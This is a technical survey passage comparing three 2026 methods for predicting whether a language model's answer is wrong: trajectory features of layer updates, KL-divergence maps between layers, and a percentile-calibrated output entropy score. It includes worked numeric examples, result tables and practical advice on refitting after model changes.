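Three methods from 2026 use features designed to depend less on raw scale. The researchers refitted each method or rebuilt its reference for each model, so the results show replication but do not show that a fitted method transfers between models.

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, treat the MLP updates at the last token of a prompt as steps along a path. If m_ℓ is the update from layer ℓ, the position after that layer is s_ℓ, the sum of the updates so far. The path ends at s_L, where L is the number of layers. They describe each layer with eleven features in four groups:

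- **Distribution over depth:** the length of the update relative to the average, and the share of the total path length covered so far.
- **Local shape:** the cosine between consecutive updates, 1 minus that cosine, and the cosine between an update and the current position.
- **Relation to the endpoint:** the cosine between the position and s_L, and four features based on the cosine between the update and s_L.
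- **Efficiency:** the distance from the start divided by the length of the path so far.

For example, the updates (3, 0) and (0, 4) lead to the endpoint (3, 4). The path has length 7 and ends 5 units from the start, so its efficiency is 5/7, or about 0.71. The cosine between the first position and the endpoint is 0.6. Making both updates ten times as long or rotating them together changes neither the efficiency nor the cosine.

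The eleven features provide fewer than eleven distinct signals, because two are numerically identical and 1 minus a cosine adds no information for a linear probe that already has the cosine.

The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty that removes many of its inputs. It receives every feature twice, once alone and once multiplied by the probability of the model's chosen option. Eusebi and colleagues tested it on nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of four-option questions. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. To compute it, they ranked answers from most to least confident, found the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaged these rates. If the third of four ranked answers is the only wrong one, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146.

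The path features beat the probability of the chosen option in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question set, with the largest gains where that probability did worst. Some AURCs, multiplied by 100, were:

| Model and question set | Option probability | Path features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.5 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum (summaries) | 42.2 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
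| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CosmosQA (reading) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The hidden-state probe was a neural network with access to every layer. The path features matched or beat it in 24 of the 45 combinations, but on HaluSum they sometimes lacked much of the information the probe detected.

Removing scale did not give the features a consistent meaning. Eusebi and colleagues compared a correct and an incorrect MMLU answer from Qwen2.5-14B, both with a probability of about 0.97. The incorrect answer's path already pointed toward its endpoint in the early layers. On HaluSum, however, a path that pointed toward its endpoint by the middle layers predicted a correct answer from the same model. These results come from different depths and tasks, and the MMLU comparison is a single pair, but a developer could not tell from the feature's definition whether a high value indicates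 a correct or an incorrect answer. In preliminary tests on question sets left out of training, the probe only sometimes beat the option probability.

The method also trained each final probe on graded answers to about 8,000 questions. The probe had about 560 inputs for a model with 28 layers, and it could perform much worse if trained on only 200 graded answers.

### Maps of divergence between layers

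Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare every layer with every other layer:

1. Take the hidden state after each layer at a relevant token, such as the last token of the answer.
2. Divide its coordinates by a fixed temperature and apply softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.
3. Compute the KL divergence from each layer's distribution to every other layer's. A model with 32 layers gives a map of 32 × 32 = 1,024 values.
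4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from the map whether the answer is correct.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B, training a separate classifier for each model and task. The comparison was a linear probe on hidden states. One measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which evaluates ranking. The other was the Brier score, based on the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The table shows the maps' advantage in percentage points, with positive numbers favoring the maps on both measures:

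| Model | AUPRC, same dataset | AUPRC, new dataset | Brier, same dataset | Brier, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.9 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.4 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.7 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +4.3 |

The maps ranked answers slightly worse on familiar datasets and slightly better on new ones. They improved the predicted probabilities more, especially for Llama.

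Unlike the path features, the maps still depend on scale. Suppose two layers have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a temperature of 1, softmax gives (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), and the divergence is 0.46 nats. If both states are ten times as long, the divergence rises to 10.0. Setting the temperature in proportion to the model's typical activation norm would remove this dependence on scale. However, the maps also change when the residual stream rotates. Rotating the original two states by 45 degrees lowers the divergence to 0.23, although a model with matching changes to its weights would make the same predictions. Two models that behave identically can therefore have different maps, so it is doubtful that one classifier would work for both.

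### Rechecking after quantization or fine-tuning

Badash and colleagues also trained classifiers on Qwen3-14B at full precision and applied them unchanged to a version with 4-bit weights. Across five datasets, the maps had an average AUPRC of 0.820, compared with 0.800 for the linear probe. The maps did better than the probe on math and MMLU but worse on questions about movies.

Both methods predicted probabilities poorly. The published Brier scores are 1 minus the mean squared error, so their averages of 0.370 and 0.317 correspond to errors of 0.63 and 0.68. Assigning every answer a 50% chance of being correct would give an error of only 0.25. A threshold set before quantization could therefore fail even if the signal still ranks answers well.

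A developer can detect a change in scale by running the original reference prompts through the modified model. If 15% of the new readings exceed the old 95th percentile, the developer should rebuild the reference. The developer also needs a fresh set of graded answers, because the signal may no longer predict errors in the same direction even if the distributions are similar. This is especially important after fine-tuning, which can change which questions the model gets wrong.

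### The Calibrated Entropy Score

The Calibrated Entropy Score applies percentile conversion to output entropy and needs no internal signals. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* describes the algorithm:

1. Compute the output entropy at every token of a set of reference answers and pool the values. One version uses only correct answers, and an unsupervised version uses all of them.
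2. For a new answer, find the mean and the maximum of its token entropies.
3. Let F(x) be the share of reference entropies that are no larger than x. The score is √(F(mean) × F(maximum)), and a high score indicates doubt.

Suppose an answer's three tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 nats, for a mean of 0.6 and a maximum of 1.5. If 80% of reference entropies are at most 0.6 and 95% are at most 1.5, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87.

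Across ten models and eight question sets, the score had a median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for the mean entropy alone. A small difference is expected, because converting the mean to a percentile doesn't change the ranking and only the maximum adds information. The score ranked third on average among 17 methods, narrowly behind two that sample ten answers to each question.

When the researchers replaced half of the reference with entropies from wrong answers, the median AUROC barely changed, from 0.6531 to 0.6533. A developer can therefore skip grading the answers at this step. Less encouragingly, grading makes little difference because token entropies in correct and wrong answers have very similar distributions, with a typical maximum gap of 10 percentage points between the two cumulative curves.

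The paper describes the scores as comparable across models and tasks without resetting the threshold, but its main experiments don't test this. Each reference came from the same model, questions and answers that the score then ranked, and AUROC doesn't use a threshold. Longer answers also tend to get higher scores even when nothing is wrong. If token entropies are independent draws from the reference, the maximum over four tokens falls at the 80th percentile on average, and the maximum over 50 falls at the 98th.

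Very short answers contain too little information. For a one-token answer, the mean and maximum are equal, and the score ranks answers exactly as output entropy does. The paper reports that performance drops for answers shorter than about ten tokens. In a simulation that drew token entropies independently, error rates were about 30% to 40% at around ten tokens and fell below 0.1% by 1,000 tokens. Real long answers could behave differently, since they often mix correct and incorrect claims.

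### When to use only the output

An output-only score is the better choice when the developer has no access to the model's internals. The Calibrated Entropy Score reached a median AUROC of 0.669 on four OpenAI models using only the 20 highest token probabilities at each position. P(True) requires an additional query asking the model whether its own answer is true, but it may be worth using on models whose internals are unavailable. It beat the Calibrated Entropy Score in 21 of 32 comparisons on the OpenAI models, but in only 4 of 48 on the six open models.

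Output scores also make sense when the developer has no graded answers, because high entropy plausibly indicates uncertainty, so the direction does not have to be fitted. They mainly reduce the grading needed, not the computation, since the path features and divergence maps also need only one forward pass. Mean output entropy is the simplest place to start because it requires no reference set, and it performed almost as well as the calibrated score.

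With full access to the model and a few hundred graded answers, a developer can test whether internal signals add anything to output entropy. The most useful comparison is on confident answers, as in Wang's tests on company filings. If the probe doesn't beat output entropy on held-out answers from the new model, the developer can leave out the internal signals and avoid refitting the probe after every update.
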